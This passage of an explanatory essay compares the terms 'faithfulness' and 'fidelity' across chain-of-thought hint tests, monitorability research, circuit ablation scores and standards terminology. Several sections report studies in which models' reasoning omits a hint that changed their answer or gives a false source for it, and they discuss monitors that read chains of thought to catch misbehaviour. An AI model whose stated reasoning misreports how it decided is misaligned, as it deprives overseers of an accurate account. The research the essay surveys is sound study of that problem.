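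The choice of judge also affects which model looks most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the panel's method and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* (2026), the companion study that supplied the data, describes the rankings as stable, although "similar" would be a more cautious description given their correlation of 0.67.

### When the text leaves the hint out

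A chain of thought that omits the hint may misstate the model's reasons, or it may just be incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse the two. A network's computation is spread over many components, so any account of it in a few sentences has to leave things out.

One study ran hint tests on three small and medium-sized models, and at least 80% of the chains of thought failed in every setting. It then applied two other tests that researchers use to measure faithfulness to the chains of thought that had failed. One replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and counts it as faithful if the answer changes. The other retrains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time, and counts the chain of thought as faithful if forgetting any step changes the answer the model gives without writing out its reasoning.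 For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains of thought that could be tested this way passed the forgetting test. Gemma-3-4b did better on the dots test and worse on the forgetting test, so these two measures also disagree with each other.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 chains of thought from Gemma mentioned it was close to 0.9. They take this as a sign of incompleteness, since extra attempts wouldn't help if the model never acknowledged the hint. But a model that mentioned the hint only 13% of the time would reach about 0.9 in 16 independent attempts, and someone who read just one of its chains of thought would miss the hint 87% of the time. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares.

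Their most interesting result is that part of a hint's influence on the answer passes through the text, even when the text doesn't mention the hint. The hint changes what the model writes, which changes the answer. Such a chain of thought does help produce the answer, but a reader can't learn from it why the reasoning took that direction.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "causal" faithfulness, which requires the answer to depend on the reasoning text, from "explanatory" faithfulness, which requires the text to reflect how the model decided. The test with the dots concerns causal faithfulness and the hint test concerns explanatory faithfulness, so a text can pass one and fail the other. This weakens Zaman and Srivastava's use of the other tests to defend texts that fail the hint test. A text that omits a minor factor can fairly be called incomplete,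 but in the hint test the omitted factor changed the answer. A lender's letter that omitted such a factor would break the rule on principal reasons.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that hint tests and similar tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, and that researchers shouldn't describe them as tests of faithfulness. None of the existing tests checks an explanation against what happens inside the model. Parcalabescu and Frank regard self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could compute its answer in one way and compose its explanation in another, yet produce texts that never conflict.

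To see whether the tests at least agree with each other, they ran each test on the same 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table gives the percentage of two models' explanations that passed each test on e-SNLI, a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

| Test | An explanation fails if | LLaMA 2-7b | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | Inserted words change the answer and it doesn't mention them | 65% | 58% |
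| Biasing features (the hint test) | A hint changes the answer and it doesn't mention the hint | 1% | 100% |
| Early answering | Cutting it short leaves the answer unchanged | 53% | 0% |
| Filler tokens | Replacing it with dots leaves the answer unchanged | 57% | 0% |
| Adding mistakes | Inserting a mistake leaves the answer unchanged | 58% | 0% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewording it changes the answer | 47% | 100% |

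GPT-2 is a much weaker model, and its answers mostly stay the same despite these alterations. It therefore scores 100% on tests where the answer should stay the same and 0% on tests where it should change. Its perfect score on the hint test also depends on Parcalabescu and Frank counting a case as passed when the hint has no effect, whereas *CRoS* and Young leave such cases out of the denominator.

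Parcalabescu and Frank propose their own score, CC-SHAP, which uses SHAP to calculate how much each word of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then measures how similar the two sets of contributions are. They present it as a step closer to the model's inner workings but still call it a measure of self-consistency. That caution seems right, because SHAP works by masking parts of the input and recording the effect on the output. CC-SHAP uses more detailed information than the other tests, but like them it relies on the model's inputs and outputs.

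Siegel and colleagues reply in an appendix that "faithfulness" is still the better name. They argue that if changing part of the input changes the model's output, then the model's reasoning process depends on that part, and a test can check whether the explanation reflects this dependence. They add that looking inside a model does not guarantee a better test. They cite a method that used internal activations to detect when a model gives an answer it "knows" to be false. Later work found that the method often picked up unrelated features instead.

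The reply succeeds for the claim that a hint test checks, which is that the hint did or didn't affect the answer. This is a fact about the process, and experimenters can establish it from outside, just as switching the applicant's zone showed that the loan model didn't use the zone. But a chain of thought contains many other claims, about which steps the model took and in what order, and a hint test doesn't check them. A chain of thought that acknowledged the hint would pass even if everything else in it were made up. Researchers who call the score "faithfulness" therefore overstate what it measures, unless they also name the claim they tested.

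Siegel and colleagues found a different flaw in tests that only look for mentions. An explanation that repeats the entire input mentions everything, so it can never fail. They instead insert words, measure how far each one shifts the model's probabilities, and correlate the shifts with whether the explanation mentions the word. In one case, the model judges whether four horses pulling a carriage are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" changes its verdict from "neutral" to "contradiction", and it explains that joyous horses aren't scrawny. The explanation mentions a word that shifted the probabilities a lot, as it should.

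The two methods give opposite results on which of Llama 2 70B's explanations look more faithful. When an inserted word changed the model's answer, its explanations omitted the word 24.1% of the time on a set of common-sense questions and 29.3% of the time on e-SNLI, so the common-sense explanations look more faithful by this measure. They look less faithful by the correlation, which was 0.083 on the common-sense questions and 0.411 on e-SNLI. The common-sense explanations tended to repeat much of the question, so they mentioned words that didn't affect the answer about as often as words that did.

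### Asking whether the text is informative

Other researchers have moved away from "faithfulness" because they hope to catch misbehaviour by having a monitor, either a person or another model, read the chain of thought. A chain of thought is monitorable if a monitor can use it to detect the behaviour in question.

Researchers relate faithfulness to monitorability in several ways. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe faithfulness tests as a proxy for monitorability and call for direct measures of monitorability as well. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, offer monitorability as a concrete alternative to faithfulness. They argue that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation as a reasoning process. Meek and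 colleagues treat monitorability as a combination of faithfulness and verbosity.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, kept the word "faithful" but defined two senses of it in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). A chain of thought is "strictly" faithful if it acknowledges using a clue. It is faithful in a "relaxed" sense if it either does that or contains every major step of the reasoning. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The text gives a false source for the calculation but includes all of its steps, so it is faithful only in the relaxed sense.

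The results depended heavily on the definition. Under the strict one, models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. Under the relaxed one, every model was faithful more than 97% of the time once the clue was too hard for it to be confident of its answer without reasoning. METR also had a language model read the chains of thought without seeing the clue and decide whether the writer had used one. It caught 99.3% of the cases where a clue was used and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. METR suggests asking whether the text is "informative enough" to reveal the behaviour of interest. That description fits the dream example better than any sense of "faithful" does, since people can learn a lot from a statement that is partly a lie.

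Monitorability isn't a synonym for faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that there can be evidence for one without the other. Li and colleagues asked models to find security flaws in code, then had a jury of language models grade the analyses using reference answers. For one model, the jury agreed with human graders on 42% of the analyses, less than the 53% it would have reached by marking every analysis correct. This failure doesn't show that the reasoning text was false. When Li and colleagues suppressed an internal signal associated with identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random signals, which is modest evidence that the stated step had a counterpart inside the model.

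For Li and colleagues, a step has "mechanistic faithfulness" only if the model represents its content internally and that representation contributes to the output. A hint test checks neither condition. Other recent papers define faithfulness similarly but measure something much closer to the old percentage agreement. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) defines faithfulness as an accurate description of the model's internal computation. To measure it, a second model reads a question and the first model's answer and chain of thought, then predicts how the first model will answer an altered version of the question. The predictions are scored against the first model's actual answers. Craven and Shavlik made the same kind of comparison in the 1990s and called it fidelity, but they used a decision tree instead of a language model to make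 the predictions.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) treats both this score and the hint test as measures of faithfulness. It adds a third measure, which compares the effect of each concept in a question with how often the explanation credits that concept.

### The share of performance a circuit keeps

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use "faithfulness" for a score that involves no written explanation. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the right continuation is "Mary". They proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads, which are components that carry information from one word to another, and grouped the heads into seven classes by function. They judged the circuit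 on faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

To score faithfulness, they disabled the rest of the model's attention heads and compared how strongly the circuit and the full model prefer "Mary" to "John". The preference is the difference between two logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write the score as

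$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[F(x)_{\text{correct}} - F(x)_{\text{incorrect}}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[M(x)_{\text{correct}} - M(x)_{\text{incorrect}}\big]} \times 100$$

where *M* is the full model, *F* is the model with everything outside the circuit disabled, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over sentences. The circuit scored 87%. A score above 100% would mean that the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does, and a negative score would mean that it prefers the wrong name.

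Two invented sentences that also give 87% show how much depends on when one takes the average.

| | Full model's preference | Circuit's preference | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Sentence 2 | 5 | 3.2 | 64% |
| Average | 3 | 2.6 | 87% from the averages, 132% as the mean of the shares |

Miller and colleagues found the same effect in the real circuit, where averaging the shares gave substantially higher scores. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the full model has almost no preference, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. So 87% describes the circuit on average, and its score on a single sentence can be very different. For Sentence 1 in the table, the circuit doubles the preference it is supposed to reproduce.

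### How to disable the rest

Researchers can't simply remove a component from a network, because later components need some input from it. Instead they overwrite its output, which they call ablation. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a set of reference sentences, and resample ablation with its output on one other sentence. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, since there is no reason it should be the network's neutral state. The same problem arose earlier with the applicant's length of residence.

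Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging over reference sentences with the same structure but three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The averages therefore preserve whatever these sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next, and remove the information about *which* name.

Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied the procedure:

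- Overwriting connections between components, instead of whole components, raised the score substantially. In the version that best matches the original hypothesis, the median was well over 100%.
- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation.
- Ablating at every word, instead of sparing the positions that the circuit specifies, also lowered the score.
- Increasing the number of reference sentences behind the averages raised it.

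Some combinations gave scores below 0%. Miller and colleagues think such results would have made the original researchers much less confident and might have led them to a different circuit. They also compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

Testing on a network whose mechanism is known may not identify the correct procedure, because the right circuit can still depend on the kind of ablation used. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny network compiled from a written program, which reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries information that the program needs, but this information is only about each character's position and is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection looks unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys it and makes the connection look essential.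 Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on this network, but all three succeeded perfectly once the right circuit was defined using the same kind of ablation as the search.

They conclude that the choice of ablation helps define the question being asked. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever determines that a name comes next, while mean ablation suits one who takes that for granted. This is a good reason to stop looking for a single correct score, but it doesn't justify every result. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) warns that a set of components can score well under zero ablation because the procedure also removed other components that were interfering with it.

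Newer formulas add to the variety. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) subtracts what remains when the whole model is ablated:

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[m(C,x) - m(\emptyset,x)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[m(M,x) - m(\emptyset,x)\big]}$$

Here *m* is the chosen measure of performance, *C* is the circuit and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If the fully ablated model still had a preference of 1, the invented circuit above would score (2.6 − 1)/(3 − 1), or 0.8, instead of 0.87. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses "faithfulness" to mean the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output probabilities and the circuit's. This is 0 when the two are identical and grows as they differ more, so lower values are better.

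*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) describes faithfulness as the proportion of the model's behaviour that a circuit explains. One of its circuits scored 3.48, although the full model scores 1 by definition. A proportion can't exceed 1, so the score is better understood as a ratio of two performances.

### An output score for a claim about process

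A circuit is a claim about how a model produces its output, specifically which components it uses and which it doesn't. But the score compares the ablated model's outputs with the full model's, which researchers on rule extraction called fidelity. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this. They want explanations to reflect the model's underlying reasoning, which they call faithfulness, and they measure it "by studying the *fidelity* of ablated models".

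The score is still better evidence about the model's process than a surrogate tree's percentage agreement. The tree is a separate program that may work quite differently from the model, whereas a circuit consists of the model's own parts with their original weights. If the circuit keeps most of the model's performance, those parts are enough to produce the behaviour under the chosen ablation. The comparison with chance is also reassuring, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested 75 circuits against 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all the random sets it was compared with.

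A circuit can reproduce a network's performance without including the whole mechanism. In the tomato network described earlier, either of the two hidden units can recognize a ripe tomato alone. A circuit containing only one of them would give all the right answers and have perfect faithfulness, although the network uses both. Completeness, which measures the performance that remains after ablating the circuit, would reveal the omission. It should be close to 0, but here it would be 1 because the other unit would still work. Neither score tests whether the account of what a circuit's parts do is correct, such as the jobs that Wang and colleagues assigned to their seven classes of heads.

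Averages can also hide a mismatch in outputs. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether circuits make the same mistakes as the full model. For the circuit that chooses between names, large gaps remained even when the replacement values were optimized to bring the circuit's outputs as close as possible to the model's. Lal and Mithal's shortened rule lists had the same weakness.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* also reverses the two words, using "normalized faithfulness" for the score based on outputs. It warns that adding a correction to the output can make a circuit match the model better without establishing the circuit's "causal fidelity".

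## What are the arguments for each word?

Most researchers use whichever word is usual in their field and don't defend it. Stumpf, Teso and Daly are an exception. In *Explainability in Focus*, their report of a 2025 seminar on better ways of evaluating explanations, held at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, they prefer "fidelity" because "faithfulness" may mislead readers through "its connotation of belief or trust".

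### The case for fidelity

The worry about connotation has some basis. People call a friend or a witness faithful, so the word can suggest honesty, and an unfaithful explanation can sound like a lie. Research on language models sometimes uses the vocabulary of lying, as in the title *Lie to Me*. Parcalabescu and Frank quote a remark by Lyu and colleagues about an explanation that "lies about what the model does under the hood", and they compare a test of a model's inner workings to a lie detector.

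But an explanation can misstate a model's reasons without anyone intending it, as when a surrogate tree fits the model poorly and shows an applicant's zone as the reason instead of income. When someone does intend to deceive, it is usually clearer to name that person. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan to someone she dislikes, claims that an AI model recommended the refusal, and makes up an explanation to match.

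Like "faithfulness," "fidelity" can mean loyalty, though the connotation is weaker, probably because engineers have used the word for so long. Stumpf and colleagues also object that the definition of faithfulness varies with the task and the type of explanation. It does, but so does the definition of fidelity, which is an average loss for surrogate models and a perturbation test for graphs.

Another argument for fidelity, reconstructed here from the history of the two words, is that it is the older term in this use. But researchers in the 1990s measured fidelity as percentage agreement, so the word's age favours keeping it for agreement with outputs. It doesn't support the seminar's definition, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's decision-making process.

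Another reconstructed argument is that "fidelity" naturally suggests a matter of degree. People speak of high and low fidelity, and nobody expects a recording to be either perfect or worthless. People also expect higher fidelity to be better, so a formula that reverses the scale can be confusing. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as the average loss between a surrogate's predictions and the model's, and remarks that "Somewhat paradoxically, lower fidelity is better."

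The main argument against the word "fidelity" is that many readers take it to mean only agreement with the model's outputs. Guidotti and colleagues define it that way in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018). Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, still defines it as how consistent a surrogate's predictions are with the model's. He also cites experiments by Guidotti that show the danger of relying on it. As the number of features grew, explanation methods that produce rules failed to recover all the features in the true conditions.

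Someone who prefers "fidelity" can answer that defining the word solves the problem. Stumpf and colleagues define it, as do Lago and colleagues. A definition helps people who read it, but people also quote scores without it. A reader who sees "fidelity: 95%" in a table could reasonably conclude that the explanation matches 95% of the model's decisions, even if the writer meant something else.

### The case for faithfulness

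One argument for faithfulness is that readers of language model research expect the word. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, takes its definition of faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg and from Lyu and colleagues, and all but one of its main chapters develop or apply ways of evaluating it. The argument is reconstructed from such usage, and it holds only within the field. Someone writing for people who extract rules from neural networks could make the same argument for fidelity.

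Another reconstructed argument for "faithfulness" is grammatical. The word has a related adjective, adverb and opposite, whereas "fidelity" has no everyday adjective, so writers who choose "fidelity" tend to borrow "faithful". In *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), Markus and colleagues describe the fidelity of an explanation as "how faithful an explanation is to the task model". Zhou did much the same in 2004.

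Jacovi and Goldberg make a more substantial case, though they argue for a distinction as much as for a word. They wanted researchers to stop confusing faithfulness with plausibility. The two words have been a familiar pair since, and a reader who sees one is likely to think of the other.

However, fidelity can also be paired with plausibility. DFKI's online catalogue of evaluation measures contrasts the two when it describes tests that compare explanations with a known answer. A test concerns fidelity if the answer comes from how researchers generated the data, and plausibility if it comes from human judgment, such as a radiologist's outline of a tumour. The catalogue acknowledges that the fidelity tests still depend on the assumption that a model with accurate predictions has learned the intended rule.

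Faithfulness also concerns the decision process, at least in Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, but recent usage has weakened this advantage. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. In its test, the observer sees the model's answer to one question, with or without the explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a similar question. This tests agreement with outputs, and the paper itself compares it to the way LIME fits a surrogate.

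*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) scores "model faithfulness" by how accurately an evaluator can predict a model's behaviour from an explanation. It warns that a score of 0.46, for example, does not mean that 46% of the statements in the explanation are true. Many readers would otherwise interpret a faithfulness score that way.

At the Dagstuhl seminar, Peter Clark described systems in which a language model writes an argument for its conclusion and then answers questions about whether it accepts each fact and inference. Clark called the explanation "faithful" if the model accepts them all, though he noted that it doesn't necessarily reflect how the model reached its conclusion.

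### Does "faithful" mean completely faithful?

A common objection to "faithfulness" is that readers tend to treat it as a yes-or-no property. Jacovi and Goldberg criticise that reading and call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They would like researchers to be able to say that a method is faithful *enough* for one use, such as classifying film reviews, but not for another, such as answering questions.

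Some papers still treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no property despite this criticism. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, an explanation method is "completely faithful" if its rules never give a positive decision where the model gives a negative one. LIME made such errors far more often on some credit data sets than on others, but the paper describes its explanations simply as "not faithful". Annotators for *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of labelled chains of thought, had to choose 1 for faithful, 0 for unfaithful or 2 for cases they couldn't determine.

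Other researchers treat faithfulness as a quantity. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measures how unfaithful a language model's answers are to its reasoning text, and finds that answers tend to be more unfaithful when the model was less certain about them. The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, and calculating them this way requires faithfulness to have degrees.

Jacovi and Goldberg criticise the habit of treating faithfulness as all-or-nothing, but they keep the word for the graded measure they want instead, so their criticism is a weak argument for replacing it. Ordinary English also allows degrees of faithfulness, since one translation can be more faithful than another. "Fidelity" has a slight advantage because it pairs easily with "high" and "low", but a writer can avoid the problem with either word by reporting a number.

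### Faithful to the model or to a source text?

A more serious problem is that "faithful" means something different in neighbouring research. When a language model summarises a document, researchers call the summary faithful if the document supports it. They use the word in the same sense for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model to use in its answer. Faithfulness in this sense is a relation between two texts, so someone can assess it without knowing how the model works.

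This usage is common in 2026. *RAC* (Kebir et al., 2026), a study of search systems that ask users clarifying questions, defines faithfulness as whether generated text remains consistent with its input. One prompt in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tells the model to report only what a document states and to "Be strictly faithful to the source," and a judge then compares the summary with the document. *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) counts explanations for students, such as an account of a programming concept, as faithful if they keep to the textbook. So a "faithful explanation" can now mean one that accurately describes a model or one that agrees with a textbook.

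The question of whether faithfulness is yes-or-no also arises for summaries. According to *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026), the usual rule is that a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the people who label summaries follow this rule. They had five language models judge every sentence in four collections of summaries, then compared these judgments with the human label for each whole summary. If people followed the rule, their labels should match the judgment of the worst sentence. On two of the collections, the labels matched the average of the sentences more closely for all five models. On the other two, they did so for three of the five.

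In one collection, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful. An annotator checked 28 of those sentences and found that the source did not support 22 of them. Even with a strict definition and only two labels, people seem to call a text faithful when *most* of it is.

The same answer can be faithful in one sense and unfaithful in the other. Suppose someone asks a model when a museum opened. The model answers from its training, then cites a retrieved document that happens to give the same date. Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues (2026), in *ORBITAI*, a test of systems that answer questions about a workplace, call an answer faithful if the available evidence supports its claims. By that standard, this answer is faithful. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, would call the citation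 correct but unfaithful, because the model did not rely on the document. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this sense, and they complain that earlier studies applied the two terms inconsistently.

Both senses can appear in the same passage. The review of earlier work in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) first discusses whether a model's written reasons "faithfully reflect the model's decision process", then covers "faithfulness-oriented" methods that check whether retrieved text supports an answer.

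This ambiguity is probably the best practical reason to avoid the bare word "faithfulness" in writing meant for several fields. Writers don't all have to switch to "fidelity", though, because naming what the explanation is faithful to also removes the ambiguity. The study of textbook explanations uses "source-faithful", and *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* uses "model faithfulness".

### Keeping both words

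An explanation can agree with a model's outputs but not with its process, as in the loan example, so it would be convenient to have a word for each kind of agreement. This is a reconstructed argument for keeping both words, and Jacovi and Goldberg's usage comes closest to it, with faithfulness for the process and fidelity for the outputs.

Other authors who keep both words divide them differently. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), Bodria and colleagues use fidelity for how well an explanation mimics the model's decisions, and faithfulness for a score between −1 and 1 computed by removing the features an explanation marks as important. *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2022) divides them similarly. In its account, researchers first used fidelity for surrogates, and this influenced later faithfulness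 scores. A still later score, "truthfulness", depends only on whether each feature's weight has the right sign.

Both papers use one word for a calculation on surrogates and the other for a calculation on feature attributions, and both calculations use the model's outputs. A reader who learned from Jacovi and Goldberg that faithfulness concerns the process would misread both papers. The division between outputs and process is also hard to remember, because neither word's everyday meaning suggests one or the other.

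An alternative is to keep one word and add adjectives. *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (2020) distinguishes "external" fidelity, how often a surrogate's decisions match the model's, from "internal" fidelity, how well the surrogate mimics the way the model makes its decisions. One suggested test of internal fidelity is to run the same explanation method on both the surrogate and the model and see how often the results agree.

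Adjectives make the terms clearer, but they tend to multiply. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines when researchers can study an open language model to learn about a closed one. It uses "prediction fidelity" for similar outputs, "attribution fidelity" for similar responses when parts of the input are missing, and "mechanistic fidelity" for similar internal workings. It adds "cross-level fidelity" for whether the open model's internals predict the closed model's attributions.

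Schneider and colleagues treat both decision fidelity and explanation fidelity, the two kinds mentioned earlier, as measures of faithfulness. The formula for explanation fidelity compares an explanation's weights with those of the trusted reference:

$$f_O = 1 - \frac{\lVert H^* - H^D \rVert}{\lVert H^* \rVert}$$

Here *H*\* is the reference explanation, *H*^D is the explanation under test, and the bars denote the overall size of a list of weights. Suppose the reference weights are (3, 2, 0) and the explanation doubles them to (6, 4, 0). The difference between the lists is as large as the reference, so explanation fidelity is 0. But decision fidelity could still be perfect, because a classifier that predicts the model's decisions from the explanations could learn to halve the weights first.

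The name "explanation fidelity" suggests agreement with the model's decision-making process, but the formula compares an explanation with a reference, typically another explanation from a tool such as LIME or SHAP. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that this reference may not be perfect. If LIME supplies the reference, an explanation that matches it exactly would get a perfect score even where LIME is wrong.

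### Correctness, descriptive accuracy and soundness

Some researchers avoid both words and use "correctness" instead. Nauta and colleagues, in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), reviewed several hundred papers and proposed twelve properties of a good explanation, all beginning with "co". One of them, correctness, is how truthful an explanation is about the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* also uses the word, which is plain and doesn't suggest loyalty.

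The drawback of "correct" is that it can also describe models and their answers. A correct explanation of an incorrect prediction is possible, but the phrase takes a moment to understand. The word also has at least two other uses in document search. Gupta and colleagues call an answer correct if it matches the expected one, so a model that wrongly finds too little evidence to answer can be faithful but incorrect. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the claim.

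The term "descriptive accuracy", which Jacovi and Goldberg trace to a 2019 paper by Murdoch and colleagues, distinguishes how accurately an explanation describes the model from how accurately the model predicts. Nauta and colleagues use the phrase to make this distinction when they define correctness. But the phrase is longer than the other terms, and it does not specify whether the explanation describes the model's behaviour or its process.

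Kulesza and colleagues use the terms soundness and completeness, which separate two faults that fidelity and faithfulness don't distinguish. A sound explanation contains only what is true of the model, and a complete one contains everything that is true of it. Suppose a lender's model refused an applicant because of low income and high debts. A letter that mentions only income is sound but incomplete. A letter that mentions income, debts and the applicant's neighborhood, which the model didn't use, is complete but not sound.

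Nauta and colleagues treat completeness as separate from correctness and divide it into two kinds. Output-completeness is how well an explanation agrees with the model's predictions, and reasoning-completeness is how much of the model's internal working it describes. These terms can describe the loan example without using either "fidelity" or "faithfulness". The rule about zones is nearly output-complete, since it matches 95% of decisions, but it is incorrect.

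"Completeness" already has other technical meanings for feature attributions and for circuits, as described earlier. Shanklin and colleagues also note that some papers use the word, like "fidelity", as a synonym for "faithfulness".

### What recent attempts at unification chose

VXAI is the most extensive recent framework for evaluating explainable AI. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) collected evaluation measures from 362 publications and sorted them into 41 groups. They classify the groups by seven desirable properties, one of which they call "fidelity". An explanation has fidelity if it reflects "the model's true reasoning". Eighteen groups measure fidelity directly and another three do so partly, more than for any other property.

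Dembinsky and colleagues merge correctness and completeness under the name "fidelity" for two reasons. An explanation misrepresents the model whether it leaves out an important feature or adds an irrelevant one, and they consider the two faults too closely connected to evaluate separately. The second reason is fair for many scores, which respond to both faults at once. But the distinction matters to a lender, whose letter may leave out minor factors but may not name a false one. Merging the properties also doesn't explain why the result should be called "fidelity", since Dembinsky and colleagues observe that the literature often uses "faithfulness", "truthfulness" and "fidelity" interchangeably.

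The catalogue's group names show how hard it is to keep to one word. Two of the groups under fidelity, both for surrogate models, are called "Output Faithfulness" and "Internal Faithfulness". Schneider and colleagues did the reverse, dividing faithfulness into two kinds of fidelity. Output Faithfulness draws on 34 publications and Internal Faithfulness on only three, so researchers have proposed far more ways of comparing a surrogate's outputs with the model's than of comparing their internal workings.

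Dembinsky and colleagues also list 30 earlier reviews with the properties each one uses. Fourteen of these include fidelity, faithfulness or correctness:

| Word | Reviews | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 6 | August 2019 to October 2022 |
| Faithfulness | 5 | November 2022 to January 2025 |
| Correctness | 3 | May 2021 to August 2023 |

Except for VXAI itself, which chose fidelity in 2025, all the reviews that chose fidelity are older than all those that chose faithfulness. This is weak evidence of a change in fashion, because there are few reviews and some reuse an earlier one's scheme. The subject may explain the choice as well as the date does, since four of the five reviews that chose faithfulness cover only feature attributions.

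The Dagstuhl seminar made the same choice that spring, in a field with many terms to unify. Across 160 publications, one participant, Timo Speith, had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI, many of them synonymous or overlapping. The seminar's report defines fidelity and lists it among the most important measures for auditing a system, but its list of measures for improving a model has "faithfulness" instead, once as a primary measure and once as a secondary one.

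## Which term do standards bodies use, and why do they want only one?

Standards bodies want one term for each concept so that everyone understands a requirement the same way. They haven't yet agreed on a term for how accurately an explanation reflects a model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "explanation accuracy". The German standards institute, DIN, uses "fidelity" in a heading. The main international document defines "behavioural accuracy", which covers only an explanation's agreement with the system's decisions.

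### One concept, one preferred term

People who write standards define a concept and then choose a term for it, whereas dictionary editors start with a word and record what people mean by it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out the standards writers' method in ISO 704, which it describes as covering the links between objects, concepts, definitions and designations (ISO, 2022). An object could be a surrogate tree that imitates a lender's model well. The concept is the property that tree shares with other accurate explanations, and the designation is the term for that property.

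The table of contents of ISO 704 lists mononymy (a concept has only one term) and monosemy (a term has only one concept). Fidelity and faithfulness meet neither condition, since researchers use both words for one concept and each word for several concepts.

Committees can't abolish synonyms, so they rate them. The preferred term comes first in an entry. Admitted terms are acceptable alternatives, and deprecated terms are ones that writers should stop using. The layout follows ISO's *Terminological entries in standards* (2011), also known as ISO 10241-1, and the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2, the drafting rules that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). An invented entry for the 1990s sense of fidelity might look like this:

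> **fidelity**
> output agreement
> DEPRECATED: faithfulness
> proportion of specified inputs for which predictions made from an explanation match the model's outputs

Here "fidelity" is the preferred term and "output agreement" is an admitted term, meaning an accepted synonym. The definition has to make sense when it replaces the term in a sentence, so "report the fidelity" becomes "report the proportion of specified inputs for which…". The definition can't contain a requirement such as "at least 95%", which belongs elsewhere in the standard.

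A committee can also separate two meanings of one word, as ISO and IEC did with "black box". Their technical specification TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (ISO/IEC, 2025), defines a "closed box" as a system from which a program can obtain only the outputs, and an "opaque box" as one that isn't interpretable in itself. Both entries give "black box" as a second term, and in a March 2025 draft ISO/IEC labelled one sense "access" and the other "explainability". A large neural network with published weights is therefore opaque but not closed, while the reverse is true of a simple scorecard that outsiders can only query over the internet.

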